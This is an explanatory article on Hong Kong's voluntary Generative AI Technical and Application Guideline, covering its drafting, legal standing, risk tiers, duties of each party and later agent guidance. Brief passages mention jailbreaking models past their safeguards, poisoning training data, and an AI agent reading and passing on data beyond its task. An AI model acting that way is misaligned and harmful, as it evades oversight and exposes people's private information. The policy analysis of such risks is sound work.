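# Hong Kong's Generative AI Guideline and the Government's Ethical AI Framework

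## The Digital Policy Office and the origin of the Guideline

The Digital Policy Office's *Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), or the Guideline, is a set of official recommendations for people who build, sell or use generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request. The Hong Kong government first issued it on 15 April 2025 and revised it that December. Following it is voluntary. Government departments have a separate, older document for their own AI projects, the Ethical AI Framework of 2021. The two are easy to confuse because the same office maintains both and publishes them on the same web page.

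Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China with its own courts and statutes. It has no legislation specifically about AI, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. On the Mainland, binding rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023.

### The office behind it

The Digital Policy Office (DPO) opened on 25 July 2024. According to the Hong Kong Government's press release that day, *Digital Policy Office established today*, the government formed it by merging the Office of the Government Chief Information Officer with the Efficiency Office. The former specialised in information technology and the latter in reorganising how departments work. The DPO belongs to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau and has three branches, for digital government, data governance and digital infrastructure.

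The Digital Policy Office's (DPO) predecessors mostly gave advice and support, but the government wanted the new office to lead. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Item for Establishment Subcommittee of Finance Committee* (2024), in which the government asked legislators to approve the merger, explains how it would do so. The DPO sets digital policies and standards for bureaux and departments (the policy-making and executive bodies of the Hong Kong government), tracks their progress and reports on it to senior officials. It can require a department to publish a catalogue of its data and to name a senior officer to coordinate data sharing. It also has some control over funding, since one of its deputy commissioners chairs the Administrative Computer Projects Committee, which approves departments' computerisation projects. DPO staff then monitor the approved projects and evaluate how well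 they worked.

It is less clear whether this gives the DPO authority over other departments. Legislators had asked whether the Commissioner for Digital Policy, who heads the DPO, would have enough power to steer them. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Background brief on the establishment of the Digital Policy Office* (2024) reports that officials said he would be able to coordinate the work efficiently with the departments' support. That answer depends on the departments' willingness to cooperate. The Commissioner reports to the permanent secretary of one bureau, and many of the departments he is supposed to steer belong to other bureaus.

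The DPO has hardly any power over private firms. The Hong Kong Legislative Council paper includes job descriptions for the Commissioner and his three deputies, and their duties toward industry are mostly promotional, such as encouraging companies to adopt information technology, supporting start-ups and smaller businesses, attracting data centres and helping a local AI industry to grow. The only ordinance in the four descriptions is the Electronic Transactions Ordinance, which deals with matters such as electronic signatures. None of the descriptions includes licensing AI systems, or inspecting or fining AI companies. The DPO therefore publishes Hong Kong's safety advice on generative AI while also promoting the development and use of AI, and it cannot punish companies that ignore the advice.

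### Pre-training, fine-tuning and inference

Much of the advice depends on where a model is in its life, and the Digital Policy Office distinguishes three stages.

In pre-training, a developer feeds a model a very large body of mostly unlabelled material. This training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until they capture the statistical patterns in the material. A language model typically learns these patterns by predicting the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In fine-tuning, someone trains the model further on a much smaller, labelled set of examples to improve it at a particular task or in a particular field. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Inference is the ordinary use of the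 model, in which it turns each input into an output and its parameters no longer change.

Questions about copyright and personal data in training material come up mainly in pre-training, when a developer gathers data in bulk, and on a smaller scale in fine-tuning. A bank or government department can also use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to its own terminology and rules, which the DPO recommends for fields where precision and confidentiality matter. At inference, the risk shifts to what users type and what they get back. If an employee pastes a customer's medical history into a chatbot, this does not immediately change the model, but the company running the chatbot may store the text and use it to train a later one. The DPO therefore wants service providers to let users opt out of having their data reused for training. Users also have to check the output themselves, because the model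 generates what is statistically likely, which can be false.

The Digital Policy Office describes today's large language models as having an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. This does not match current practice, since most chat models have only a decoder. None of the recommendations depends on this description.

### Who wrote it

The DPO commissioned the Guideline from the Hong Kong Generative AI Research and Development Center (HKGAI), which is led by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. HKGAI was founded in 2023 and receives public funding through AIR@InnoHK, a research cluster for AI and robotics. It mainly builds large language models suited to Hong Kong's languages and culture, along with applications that run on them, some of which civil servants use.

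The Guideline's acknowledgements name three lead authors, who all hold posts at both the university and the centre. Sirui Han is an assistant professor and runs HKGAI's large language model division. Yike Guo is the university's provost and HKGAI's director. Hongying Huang advises the university and is HKGAI's chief operating officer. The list includes nobody from the DPO, the privacy regulator or a private company.

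Industry had some part in developing the Guideline. According to the Hong Kong Government's announcement of 15 April 2025, *Digital Policy Office releases Hong Kong Generative Artificial Intelligence Technical and Application Guideline*, HKGAI studied the subject, drawing on practical applications and industry feedback, and made recommendations, which the DPO considered before issuing the final text. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Hong Kong released GenAI Technical and Application Guideline* (2025), adds international best practice to the sources. It is hard to judge how much the feedback mattered because the announcement does not identify the companies that gave it or any recommendation that changed as a result.

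HKGAI, which wrote the Guideline's advice to developers, trains models and is therefore a Technology Developer itself. The Guideline uses that term for whoever creates, trains or maintains the underlying models or commissions that work. This raises an obvious worry about HKGAI's impartiality. The government presents its practical experience as a qualification, which seems right for the technical passages, since people who have built a model know a good deal about how it fails. Experience is a weaker defence on the question of how strict the rules for developers should be, because HKGAI has an interest in the answer. Still, the Guideline recommends outside audits of developers from the development stage onwards, and one passage places responsibility for accuracy on developers and providers rather than users.

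On the day the Guideline was released, the Commissioner for Digital Policy, Tony Wong, spoke about it at a forum on large AI models, part of the World Internet Conference's Asia-Pacific summit. The government said the Guideline's primary objective was to balance AI innovation, application and responsibility in a framework "with local characteristics". Wong said he hoped the Guideline would help people develop and apply the technology safely and foster its widespread adoption in Hong Kong. Two months later, the DPO's George Chan gave a talk on the city's AI policy. In his slides, *Governing the Future* (Chan, 2025), the Guideline comes directly after a page headed "Pro-Innovation Approach".

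### Versions 1.0 and 1.1

The current text is version 1.1, dated December 2025. It has no list of amendments, so readers cannot tell from the document alone everything that has changed since April. But the Digital Policy Office's *人工智能道德框架* (2025), the Chinese edition of the Ethical AI Framework, reached version 2.0 in the same month and has a table of every revision since June 2023.

Descriptions of the first version allow a partial comparison. Chan's slides from June 2025 already contain the four risk tiers with the same measures attached to each, the three groups of addressees and the five governing principles. *HK releases guideline concerning generative AI* (2025), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, defines the three groups much as the December text does. Dates inside version 1.1 also suggest a light revision. The most recent dated event in the body is a checklist that the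 Privacy Commissioner, the regulator for personal data, published in March 2025, a month before the first release. The text also lists GPT-4o, o1 and o1-mini as possible engines for ChatGPT, though OpenAI had superseded these models by December. The revision most likely left the structure alone, but it could have changed a fair amount of wording.

The Guideline's reference list includes three Mainland technical standards numbered 2025. They cover the security of training data, the security of data annotation (labelling examples for training) and basic security requirements for generative AI services. If the DPO added them in December, that would suggest some movement towards Mainland practice between the two versions. The year in their numbers fits either version, so it is unclear whether it did. Listing the standards as references does not make them binding in Hong Kong.

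There is no sign of a version after 1.1. In March 2026 the Hong Kong Government told legislators that the Digital Policy Office (DPO) continuously updates both documents. But the DPO's web page *Policies, Laws, Guidelines and Technical Standards*, which covers events as late as April 2026, still dates the latest revisions to December 2025.

### Legal standing

A company faces no penalty for ignoring the Guideline, though some of the wording could suggest otherwise. The Guideline often uses "must", and for the most dangerous class of system it refers to "full prohibition" and legal liability for developers. These phrases have legal force only where another law already provides it.

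The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, which the Privacy Commissioner enforces, applies to personal data, and the Copyright Ordinance applies to training material and to output that resembles someone's work. Skipping an audit that the Guideline recommends does not in itself break the law, but a provider that mishandles its customers' personal data may well have broken the privacy ordinance, whether or not it has read the Guideline. The legislator Sunny Tan made the same distinction in March 2026, when he asked the Hong Kong Government how it encourages overseas providers to "make reference to" the two documents and how it ensures that those providers comply with Hong Kong legislation.

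Copyright is another area where the Guideline's advice is not enough. In July 2024 the government opened a consultation on amending the Copyright Ordinance to add an exception for text and data mining, which would permit reasonable use of protected works for computational analysis. The exception would greatly benefit developers who train models on such works, but only an amendment to the ordinance can create it.

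The Digital Policy Office's web page *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* states that government departments "should" adopt the framework's principles, practices and assessment questionnaire in their AI projects. No comparable instruction applies to private firms. Departments also have a third document, the AI Adoption Guide, which the Social Welfare Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page describes as a collection of strategies, checklists and tips for writing prompts.

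| Document | Whom it is for | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical AI Framework | Bureaux and departments running AI or big data projects; an adapted version for other organisations | Departments should adopt it; for others, general reference |
| The Guideline | Developers, service providers and users of generative AI in Hong Kong | Voluntary |
| AI Adoption Guide | Bureaux and departments taking up AI tools | Internal guidance |

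The categories overlap. A department whose staff draft letters with a chatbot is also a user of generative AI, so the Guideline's advice to users applies to it too.

### The case for voluntary guidance

The Digital Policy Office explains in the appendix why Hong Kong prefers advice to regulation. It starts by observing that many other jurisdictions use non-binding frameworks, which let a government promote responsible use without strict rules that might hold back innovation. It cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which offers companies detailed guidance on internal governance, risk management and operations. It also cites Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which put human rights, data protection and social acceptance first and encourage the parties involved to reduce risks together.

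The DPO concludes that frameworks like Singapore's and Japan's "demonstrate" that non-binding guidelines can work. That word is too strong, because the appendix shows only that the two governments chose this approach and gives no evidence about whether companies there behaved differently afterwards. The appendix also describes two large jurisdictions that chose binding rules instead. The Mainland did so in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four risk classes much like the Guideline's and attaches legal duties to them.

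A better argument against a new AI statute is that Hong Kong's existing ordinances may already cover the main harms, in which case a statute would add less than it might elsewhere. The DPO considers the privacy ordinance sufficient for disputes over personal data in AI systems, and it points out that industry regulators issue their own rules and guidance. The argument is strongest for privacy, which has a statute and a regulator to enforce it. It is much weaker for problems such as an opaque or unreliable model that involves no breach of privacy or copyright.

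The DPO also argues that companies can try out some risky applications under self-regulation or in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where a firm tests a product before general release. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority runs one for banks with Cyberport, a government-owned technology company. The remaining reason is economic, as the drafters expect a gradual approach to keep the city attractive to international investors and secure its place as a regional technology hub.

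Binding requirements could still come later. The appendix lists "mandating clear labelling and traceability of AI-generated content" among its measures against deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of people. The Guideline cannot mandate anything, so such a measure would need a law.

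## What the Guideline says about risk and asks of each party

The Digital Policy Office begins its advice by distinguishing faults in a model from risks that appear once a company turns the model into a product and people start using it.

### Faults of the model and risks of the service

The best-known fault is hallucination, where a model's output contradicts the facts or the user's instructions. The DPO accepts that developers can reduce it but not eliminate it. Bias can come from unbalanced training data, from the design of the algorithm or from the way developers measure success. Even the people who built a model often cannot explain a particular output, which makes errors hard to fix and blame hard to assign. A small change in the wording of a question can produce a very different answer. An attacker can also poison a model by planting corrupted examples in its training data.

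The DPO also lists mathematical reasoning as a weakness, writing that generative AI makes errors even in simple tasks such as counting and that academics still debate whether models reason or merely imitate. This assessment is out of date. In July 2025, five months before the DPO revised the text, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026 AI systems proved results that had been open for decades. The assessment is also hard to reconcile with the DPO's own list of uses, which includes carrying out mathematical proofs.

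Once a company offers a model to the public, people can use it to make violent or pornographic material, or come across such material without asking for it. They can produce convincing rumours cheaply and in bulk. They can also jailbreak the model by using carefully worded prompts to get past its safeguards. A chat service also collects what its users type and upload, and may leak it. The DPO adds that the authorities remain committed to the speech rights in the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document. Most of its examples of prohibited uses are plainly criminal, such as writing malicious code, but it is much harder to define the limits of one of them, false information intended to cause "public disruption".

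The division helps show which party can fix a problem. Only a developer can retrain the underlying model, and only a provider can decide how long to keep its customers' chats. Some problems belong on both sides. The DPO lists jailbreaking as a service risk, but a jailbreak often works because the model's training left a weakness.

### The four risk tiers

The DPO then sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. Its examples go beyond generative AI.

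| Tier | Definition and examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | "Existential threats", such as uses that cause harm or affect human safety, and subliminal manipulation | Full prohibition; legal liability for development and deployment |
| High risk | Critical infrastructure systems, such as healthcare diagnostics and autonomous vehicles | Conformity assessments; a human in the loop; real-time monitoring |
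| Limited risk | Moderate effect on society, such as recruitment tools and educational AI | Transparency obligations; an opt-out for users; annual compliance audits |
| Low risk | Minimal-risk applications, such as spam filters and creative tools | Self-certification |

As a voluntary document, the Guideline cannot impose bans, liability or annual audits, even though its measures resemble those of a statute. The DPO also does not specify who should carry out conformity assessments (checks that a product meets set requirements), what standard they should use or who should receive a self-certification. A company that wants to follow the table has to devise its own procedure.

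The definitions also overlap. If affecting human safety puts a system in the top tier, diagnostic software and self-driving cars belong there, yet the DPO places them one tier lower. It presumably means to ban systems whose purpose or normal effect is harmful. Annual audits appear only in the limited tier, which is strange because a hospital's diagnostic system needs an audit at least as much as a recruitment tool does. Each tier is probably meant to include the measures of the tiers below it, but the DPO does not say so.

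### Recruitment and education in the EU's list

The four tiers have similar names to the European Union's but different contents. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists as high-risk the systems used to recruit or select people, in particular those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. It also lists systems that decide admissions to schools and universities, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in exams. Educational software that does none of these things, such as a program that only explains a lesson, is not on the list.

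A Hong Kong company could therefore follow the DPO's table correctly and treat a product as moderate-risk when EU law classes it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of a tool that scores CVs and picks out the top five candidates. The Commission classes it as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decisions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Employment Spotlight* that adding a human to the process does not by itself change the class. Software that only schedules interviews or organises CVs in a searchable database is not classed as high-risk.

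The EU's duties for these systems do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

The DPO's choice is harder to reconcile with other official advice in Hong Kong. In 2024 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a model framework for organisations that buy AI systems. It gives the assessment of job applicants as an example of a use that may carry higher risk, alongside credit scoring and AI-assisted medical imaging. For high-risk systems it recommends a human in the loop, meaning that a person keeps control of the decision. In its table, the DPO asks for a human in the loop only in the high-risk tier, so an employer who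 read only the table might let software reject applicants on its own.

Elsewhere in the Guideline, the DPO is more cautious. It recommends more human oversight for systems with more impact, and tells users not to adopt generated content without human verification. It does not explain why it put recruitment in the limited tier, but may have done so because it defined the high-risk tier by critical infrastructure, which does not include hiring. The PCPD has the better argument, because losing a job opportunity can do a person lasting harm even if the effect on society is moderate.

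### Risks by stage, and the principles

The Digital Policy Office also follows a generative AI project through four stages, from the first plans to daily use.

In planning and data collection, the main danger is data that is biased, poisoned or gathered without permission. The remedy is to use varied sources, filter out harmful material and obtain authorisation. During model development, a model may fit its training data so closely that it repeats it instead of generalising from it, so developers should choose measures that reveal this before release. In deployment and integration, one component can inherit another's permissions, which might give a chatbot access to files its users should never see, so the DPO recommends strict access controls. In usage and maintenance, the model's answers may reveal personal or confidential information, including material from documents it looks up. Providers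 should keep records of use only with users' consent and within privacy law.

The Guideline lists five "dimensions" that the parties should examine for risk: personal data privacy, intellectual property, crime prevention, reliability and trustworthiness, and system security. Its five principles for how the parties should behave are compliance with laws and regulations, security and transparency, accuracy and reliability, fairness and objectivity, and practicality and efficiency. Under the first principle, exporters should follow the stricter rule wherever another industry or country demands more than Hong Kong does. The last principle is unusual in a document about risk, and DLA Piper drew attention to it because it calls for developers and providers to keep making the technology more useful.

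### What developers should do

The DPO wants a Technology Developer to set up four teams. The data team, under a named leader, makes sure the company obtained its training data lawfully and that the data is balanced and accurate. The algorithm engineering team works on the model's security and fixes vulnerabilities. Before release, the quality control team tests the model, including its resistance to deliberate attacks. It also sets measurable targets for accuracy. The compliance team reviews models for effects on public safety and ethics, and documents how the models work.

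The Guideline also asks developers to disclose their sources of training data where feasible and to undergo audits of accuracy, bias, harmful output and privacy. These measures suit a large laboratory, but the Guideline counts individuals as developers too and offers no lighter version for a start-up with two employees.

For high-risk content, such as deepfakes, images of identity documents and financial materials, the DPO calls for "irremovable watermarks" or embedded codes that make the content traceable. It does not explain how to make a watermark irremovable. This is hardest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because people who run them on their own computers can often delete the code that adds the watermark.

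### What providers should do

A Service Provider should choose a base model that complies with Hong Kong law and make sure its own service does not produce illegal content. Before a wide launch, it should run a small pilot with a defined purpose and group of users. It should assess risks at several levels, from the quality of the training data to the reliability of its suppliers, and reassess them when the system changes significantly. Independent auditors should regularly check the service's quality, safety and compliance.

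The DPO says providers should label generated images and videos, but elsewhere it asks developers to label output and users to disclose AI involvement. The overlap may be deliberate, in case one party fails to act. However, because the work is not divided between them, each party can assume that another has done it.

The recommended opt-out from having data reused for training could mislead a provider about the law. The PCPD explains that the privacy ordinance forbids using personal data for a new purpose unless the person has given express and voluntary consent. If a customer gave personal data to obtain a service, and training a future model is a new purpose, the customer's failure to opt out does not amount to such consent. The DPO mentions explicit consent in another passage but does not connect it to the opt-out.

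### What users should do

The DPO advises users to check output before relying on it, state when AI helped to produce content or make a decision, and remove identifying details from personal data before entering it. It also advises them to look for possible infringements of copyright, trade marks and patents. This is a lot to expect for minor uses, such as writing a birthday message, but the DPO does not adjust the advice for them.

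The advice to organisations is more practical. The DPO wants each one to have a written policy on generative AI, and most of the contents it suggests come from a checklist by the Privacy Commissioner. The policy should say which tools and devices employees may use, what information they may enter, what they may do with the output and how they should store it. It should also explain how to report an incident, such as a colleague pasting confidential data into a public chatbot, and what happens to employees who break the rules.

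### Advice for particular industries

An appendix adds recommendations for nine industries. In healthcare, providers must warn users that generated content may contain errors, and a licensed professional should review the content before anyone uses it in a diagnosis. Data collected for healthcare should not be used in insurance or job recommendations. In legal work, output should cite the original legal texts, and lawyers should keep sensitive cases out of public AI services that lack confidentiality guarantees.

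The advice on finance contains two standards. The Digital Policy Office suggests that customers should, if possible, opt in to generative AI knowingly. It also cites a 2024 circular by the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the banking regulator, which asks banks to let customers opt out as far as practicable in the early stage of deployment. If a bank cannot offer an opt-out, it should let customers request a review of the AI's decision. A bank would do best to start from the circular, since its own regulator issued it.

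Under the industry advice for education, a human teacher should always review final marks when AI has helped to grade exams. The table requires nothing this strict for educational AI, which suggests the industry advice is a better guide than the tiers wherever it covers the case.

### Who is responsible for a false output

Two of the Guideline's statements about responsibility seem to contradict each other. The DPO tells developers that responsibility for accuracy must rest "with developers and providers, not users". But in its advice to users, it holds whoever disseminates generated content ultimately responsible if that content may affect society, the economy or culture, and expects users to verify the content's authenticity first.

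Suppose a chatbot invents a quotation from a company's chairman and a blogger publishes it. The blogger is responsible for the error under the second statement but not under the first.

We can reconcile the two by separating making the error from publishing it. The developer and provider are responsible for supplying a tool that fabricates quotations and for failing to warn users when it cannot verify them, while the blogger is responsible for publishing the quotation without checking it. This division is fair because each party is responsible for the step it controls, and it stops a provider from escaping blame by telling users in small print to check everything.

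But this reading abandons the plain meaning of "not users", because a duty to verify authenticity is a responsibility for accuracy. It also doesn't settle how to divide any loss the chairman suffers. The DPO says there should be a mechanism to allocate responsibility clearly, but concedes that opaque models make it difficult to trace the source of an error. In a dispute, a court would apply ordinary law, such as contract or defamation, and neither statement would bind it.

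The first statement may not have been in the original draft. It appears among proposals that the DPO says will enhance the "overall effectiveness of the Guideline", which sounds more like a comment on a draft than part of one. If so, the drafters may have added it without revising the advice to users.

### An example: a CV-screening assistant

Suppose a Hong Kong firm downloads an open-weight language model, fine-tunes it on old job applications and sells it to employers as an assistant that ranks CVs. Under the Digital Policy Office's table, this is a limited-risk system, so the firm should be transparent about it, offer users an opt-out and arrange an annual audit. Given the PCPD's view of hiring, the firm would also be wise to have a recruiter make the decision. If it sells to employers in the EU, it should prepare for the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

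DLA Piper pointed out that one organisation can have several roles at once. The firm that sells the assistant is a Service Provider, and its fine-tuning also makes it a Technology Developer.

| Party | Role in the Guideline | Main recommendations | Main legal duties in Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that released the model | Technology Developer | Test for bias and security; disclose data sources where feasible; undergo audits | Privacy and copyright law, where they apply to its training data |
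| The firm | Service Provider and Technology Developer | Check the old applications for bias; run a pilot; assess risks; hire independent auditors; explain how the ranking works | Comply with the model's licence; comply with the privacy ordinance when it uses personal data for its own purposes |
| Employer | Service User | Adopt a written policy; check the rankings; disclose the use of AI | Comply with the privacy and anti-discrimination ordinances |
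| Job applicant | None | None | None; holds rights under these ordinances |

Privacy law divides the parties differently. The PCPD distinguishes a data user, who controls the collection or use of personal data, from a data processor, who handles it only on someone else's behalf. The employer is a data user, so it must tell applicants how their data will be used, collect no more than it needs, keep the data secure and erase it when it is no longer needed. It must also protect the data it passes to the firm, by contract or other means. The firm is probably only a processor while it ranks CVs for the employer, but it is likely to become a data user too once it trains its own model on them, because it is then using the data for its own purposes. The old applications are therefore the firm's greatest legal risk, since the applicants were seeking a job and probably never agreed to help build a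 product.

The two companies need different advice from the regulator. According to Slaughter and May's *HK Data Privacy Commissioner’s new model framework*, the 2024 framework is for organisations that buy and use AI, like the employer, while the 2021 guidance focuses on developers and vendors, like the firm.

Anti-discrimination law applies whether a person or a computer ranks job applicants. Hong Kong Baptist University's *Equal Opportunities in Employment*, a note for its recruiting staff, lists the unlawful grounds as sex, marital status, pregnancy, breastfeeding, disability, family circumstances and race. Marking down applicants for gaps in employment could break the law, even if the AI assistant doesn't use sex as a factor, when this disadvantages women who left work to have children and the employer cannot justify the criterion. GovHK, the government's website, offers employers codes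 of practice on several of the anti-discrimination ordinances and on personal data in human resources.

The audits, the pilot and the written policy are only advice, but a firm would be reckless to skip the testing. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* describes a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group submitted identical CVs to identical job listings, ten at a time, and the same CV received different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both platforms also preferred CVs written by ChatGPT to human-written ones, even though these left out the names of employers and universities. The test covered only two products and did not measure discrimination by sex or race, but it revealed inconsistent scoring, a basic failure that a firm could detect in a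 pilot by submitting the same CV several times.

The Guideline gives the least attention to the applicant, who has the most to lose. The limited tier lets users opt out, but the user of this assistant is the employer, so the table gives no such choice to an applicant who would rather have a person read their CV. The DPO tells providers to respect the rights of people whose data they handle and to inform them how they use it, but these duties don't amount to a right to human review.

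Another gap is age, which the DPO's fairness principle includes, although Hong Kong has no statute against age discrimination in hiring. The Standard's *EOC to step up AI education to prevent hiring discrimination* reports that legislators raised AI bias against older applicants at a meeting in March 2026. Linda Lam, who chairs the Equal Opportunities Commission, the city's anti-discrimination body, promised more public education and said that AI itself is neutral. But the Guideline, which she welcomed, describes bias that enters a model during training, before employers use it.

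## How the Guideline was received and what followed

Commercial law firms began writing about the Guideline within weeks of its release, mostly to tell business clients what it contains.

### Summaries and assessments

The firms usually give their own opinions in a few sentences at the end, and these are favourable. DLA Piper approved of a "business-centric and light-touch" approach that should appeal to investors. Hauzen's *Navigating Hong Kong's New Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) calls the Guideline a useful first step. In *Shaping Hong Kong's AI Future*, an article for ONC Lawyers, Wai (2025) went further and described a "robust institutional framework", though he thought it would need continuing evaluation and public engagement.

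These opinions are weak evidence that the Guideline is good. Law firms are unlikely to attack the government's work in a note to clients, and the opinions may not be independent of each other. Hauzen calls the Guideline a "timely reminder" that using AI carries legal and ethical risks, and two months later Wai called it an "important reminder" of the same thing in nearly the same sentence. Hauzen, Wai, DLA Piper and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner don't question the low tier for recruitment tools, mention the conflicting statements about who is responsible for false output, or cite any independent criticism.

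Some of the summaries also make the Guideline sound stricter than it is. In a note to clients, DLA Piper writes that service providers are "required" to prevent illegal output and should "fulfill the obligations" of their roles, although it also calls the Guideline non-binding.

Legislators have mostly pushed for wider use of AI. In May 2026 they passed a non-binding motion urging the government to speed up AI adoption in every industry (Li, 2026, *Hong Kong lawmakers push AI strategy to boost economy, address workforce concerns*). The debate also covered job losses and the need for stronger regulatory safeguards. Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation, technology and industry, promised research subsidies and more computing facilities, and said the government would address the effect on employment.

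### The dispute over voluntary guidance

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that the government can change it quickly. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner argued that AI is developing too fast to predict, so soft law can support both innovation and compliance. The Digital Policy Office (DPO) revised the Guideline within eight months, whereas an ordinance must pass the legislature. A statute written in 2023 might also have defined AI in terms of chatbots. DLA Piper shared the DPO's confidence in existing law and expected Hong Kong to keep relying on soft law and industry self-regulation, particularly in banking, but Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner left open whether Hong Kong would need new statutes as AI matures.

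Officials put more weight on usefulness. In an October 2025 speech, the Hong Kong Government said it had wanted a practical framework with contributions from professionals, and called the resulting advice "pragmatic and actionable". *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance*, a set of slides by the Acting Commissioner for Digital Policy (Cheung, 2026), summed up the policy as development "steered by safety and driven by application".

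Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said at a forum on 2 December 2026 that high-level principles need to become clear legal frameworks, mechanisms for assigning responsibility and practical standards, according to the Xinhua news agency report *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026). Shum, whose university leads the centre that drafted the Guideline, was talking about AI governance in general, but his list describes the Guideline's weaknesses well. The Guideline has principles and some practical standards, but it cannot create law, and its account of responsibility is muddled.

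The lack of penalties also puts careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. If two companies sell similar chatbots and only one pays for the independent audits and the pilot that the Guideline recommends, the other has lower costs and faces no penalty. This is less of a problem in banking, where the Hong Kong Monetary Authority supervises firms and can ask what they have done, but a start-up selling a homework assistant has no such supervisor.

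The government has partly conceded the point about the law. In March 2026 the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, began setting up a working group of several departments to review Hong Kong's legislation. According to the government's news report on the first meeting, *SJ convenes meeting on AI* (2026), he called for a prompt review to keep the legal framework up to date. By September he was saying that accidents caused by AI products would raise many new legal questions, including who should be liable. This is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law already covers the main harms. The government now seems to want general advice to stay voluntary while its lawyers look for specific gaps in the law, which is sensible if the reviews lead to anything.

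The review won't necessarily make the law stricter. The Hong Kong Government gives the group's full name as the Inter-Departmental Working Group to Review Legislation to Support Wider Application of AI, so it could spend much of its time removing legal obstacles to AI. Cheung's slides list both mitigating risks and promoting widespread adoption.

### Attendances, templates and surveys

The government's main figures on uptake come from a training programme. Digital Watch's *Hong Kong launches AI-focused cybersecurity initiatives for 2026* gives its English name as the Secure AI@Work Enablement Campaign and reports that the DPO planned it for the second half of 2026. The DPO's partner is the Hong Kong Internet Registration Corporation (HKIRC), which manages the city's internet domain names. In November the government gave legislators the first results, which the news site METROHK reported in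 *立會九題：政府推計劃助企業安全用AI* (陳, 2026). By October the programme had recorded about 14,000 attendances at free training and generated about 1,200 templates for company AI policies. It also offered 150 free one-to-one consultations.

None of this shows that the Guideline changed anyone's practice. The first figure is given in 人次, which means attendances, so someone who went to three sessions is counted three times. A company may generate a template but never adopt it or enforce it. The 150 consultations are places on offer, and some may not have been taken up. Even if every template became a working policy, the programme might have been the cause rather than the Guideline, or managers already worried about leaks might have written a policy anyway.

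HKIRC surveyed 800 organisations and found that 94 per cent had used AI tools. Of those, 63 per cent had no internal AI policy for their employees. Having such a policy is one of the Guideline's most basic recommendations for organisations. Among the same users, 68 per cent had provided no AI training. At almost half of the organisations, employees had used unauthorised AI tools.

The Privacy Commissioner's office found much better practice when it checked 60 organisations in January 2026. Human Resources Online's *Nearly 80% of Hong Kong organisations adopt “human-in-the-loop” approach* reports that more than 90 per cent of them used AI in daily operations. Of those that processed personal data with AI, nearly 80 per cent kept a human in the loop and over 80 per cent had trained their employees.

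The two results on training differ widely, but both can be true. The Commissioner's percentages cover only organisations that use AI on personal data. These organisations have a legal reason to be careful, and they are likely to present themselves well to the regulator. HKIRC's sample is also more than ten times as large. Its figures are probably the better guide to ordinary businesses.

Neither result isolates the effect of the Guideline. A company that keeps a human in the loop may have been following the Privacy Commissioner's 2024 advice, or no advice at all. A better study would compare the same organisations before and after April 2025 and ask which documents they had used, though researchers would now have to rely on people's memories for the earlier period.

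### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in other systems in pursuit of a goal, with limited human direction. The Guideline has one paragraph on agents, which soon looked inadequate. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, came out in November 2025, a month before version 1.1 of the Guideline, and the law firm Freshfields describes a huge uptake across China. Researchers soon reported several security vulnerabilities in it. On 16 March 2026, the Privacy Commissioner issued an alert about OpenClaw and similar systems (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Freshfields noted that Hong Kong had no regulation specific to agents at the time, so the Commissioner referred companies to its general AI framework and the privacy ordinance.

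In April the legislator Michelle Tang asked whether officials would write security guidelines for organisations outside the government and for individual users, modelled on the government's own. The Hong Kong Government consulted the Department of Justice and began its answer with two existing documents, the Ethical AI Framework and the Guideline. *孫東赴烏鎮峰會推AI發展策略* (陳, 2026) reports that seven months later, at a conference in Wuzhen, Sun Dong announced a further government guideline, due in 2027, on managing the security of AI agents.

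That will be more than a year after OpenClaw's release, which weakens the argument for choosing advice over legislation because it is faster. Officials can revise advice faster than legislators can pass a law, but this only helps if they do it promptly.

The Privacy Commissioner acted sooner, publishing guidance on 25 August 2026 for organisations on protecting personal data when they use AI agents. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) summarises the guidance, which highlights three risks: extensive access to data, function creep (using data for more than its original purpose) and inaccurate data. For example, an employee might give an agent access to her mailbox so that it can arrange a business trip. The agent needs her flight dates, but it can also read a colleague's sick note, and might pass the note's contents to a hotel or use them in a later task.

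The PCPD makes nine recommendations in the guidance. An organisation should set clear rules about which information and systems an agent may use for a given purpose. The travel agent in the example should therefore have access to a calendar but not the whole mailbox. The organisation should also tell people in its privacy statements that an agent processes their data, and set maximum periods for keeping that data. To reduce errors, the PCPD suggests human review, fine-tuning for the context, and chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in intermediate steps. Human review is the most dependable of these, because a model that reasons carefully can still make mistakes if it starts with incorrect information, such as a wrong address.

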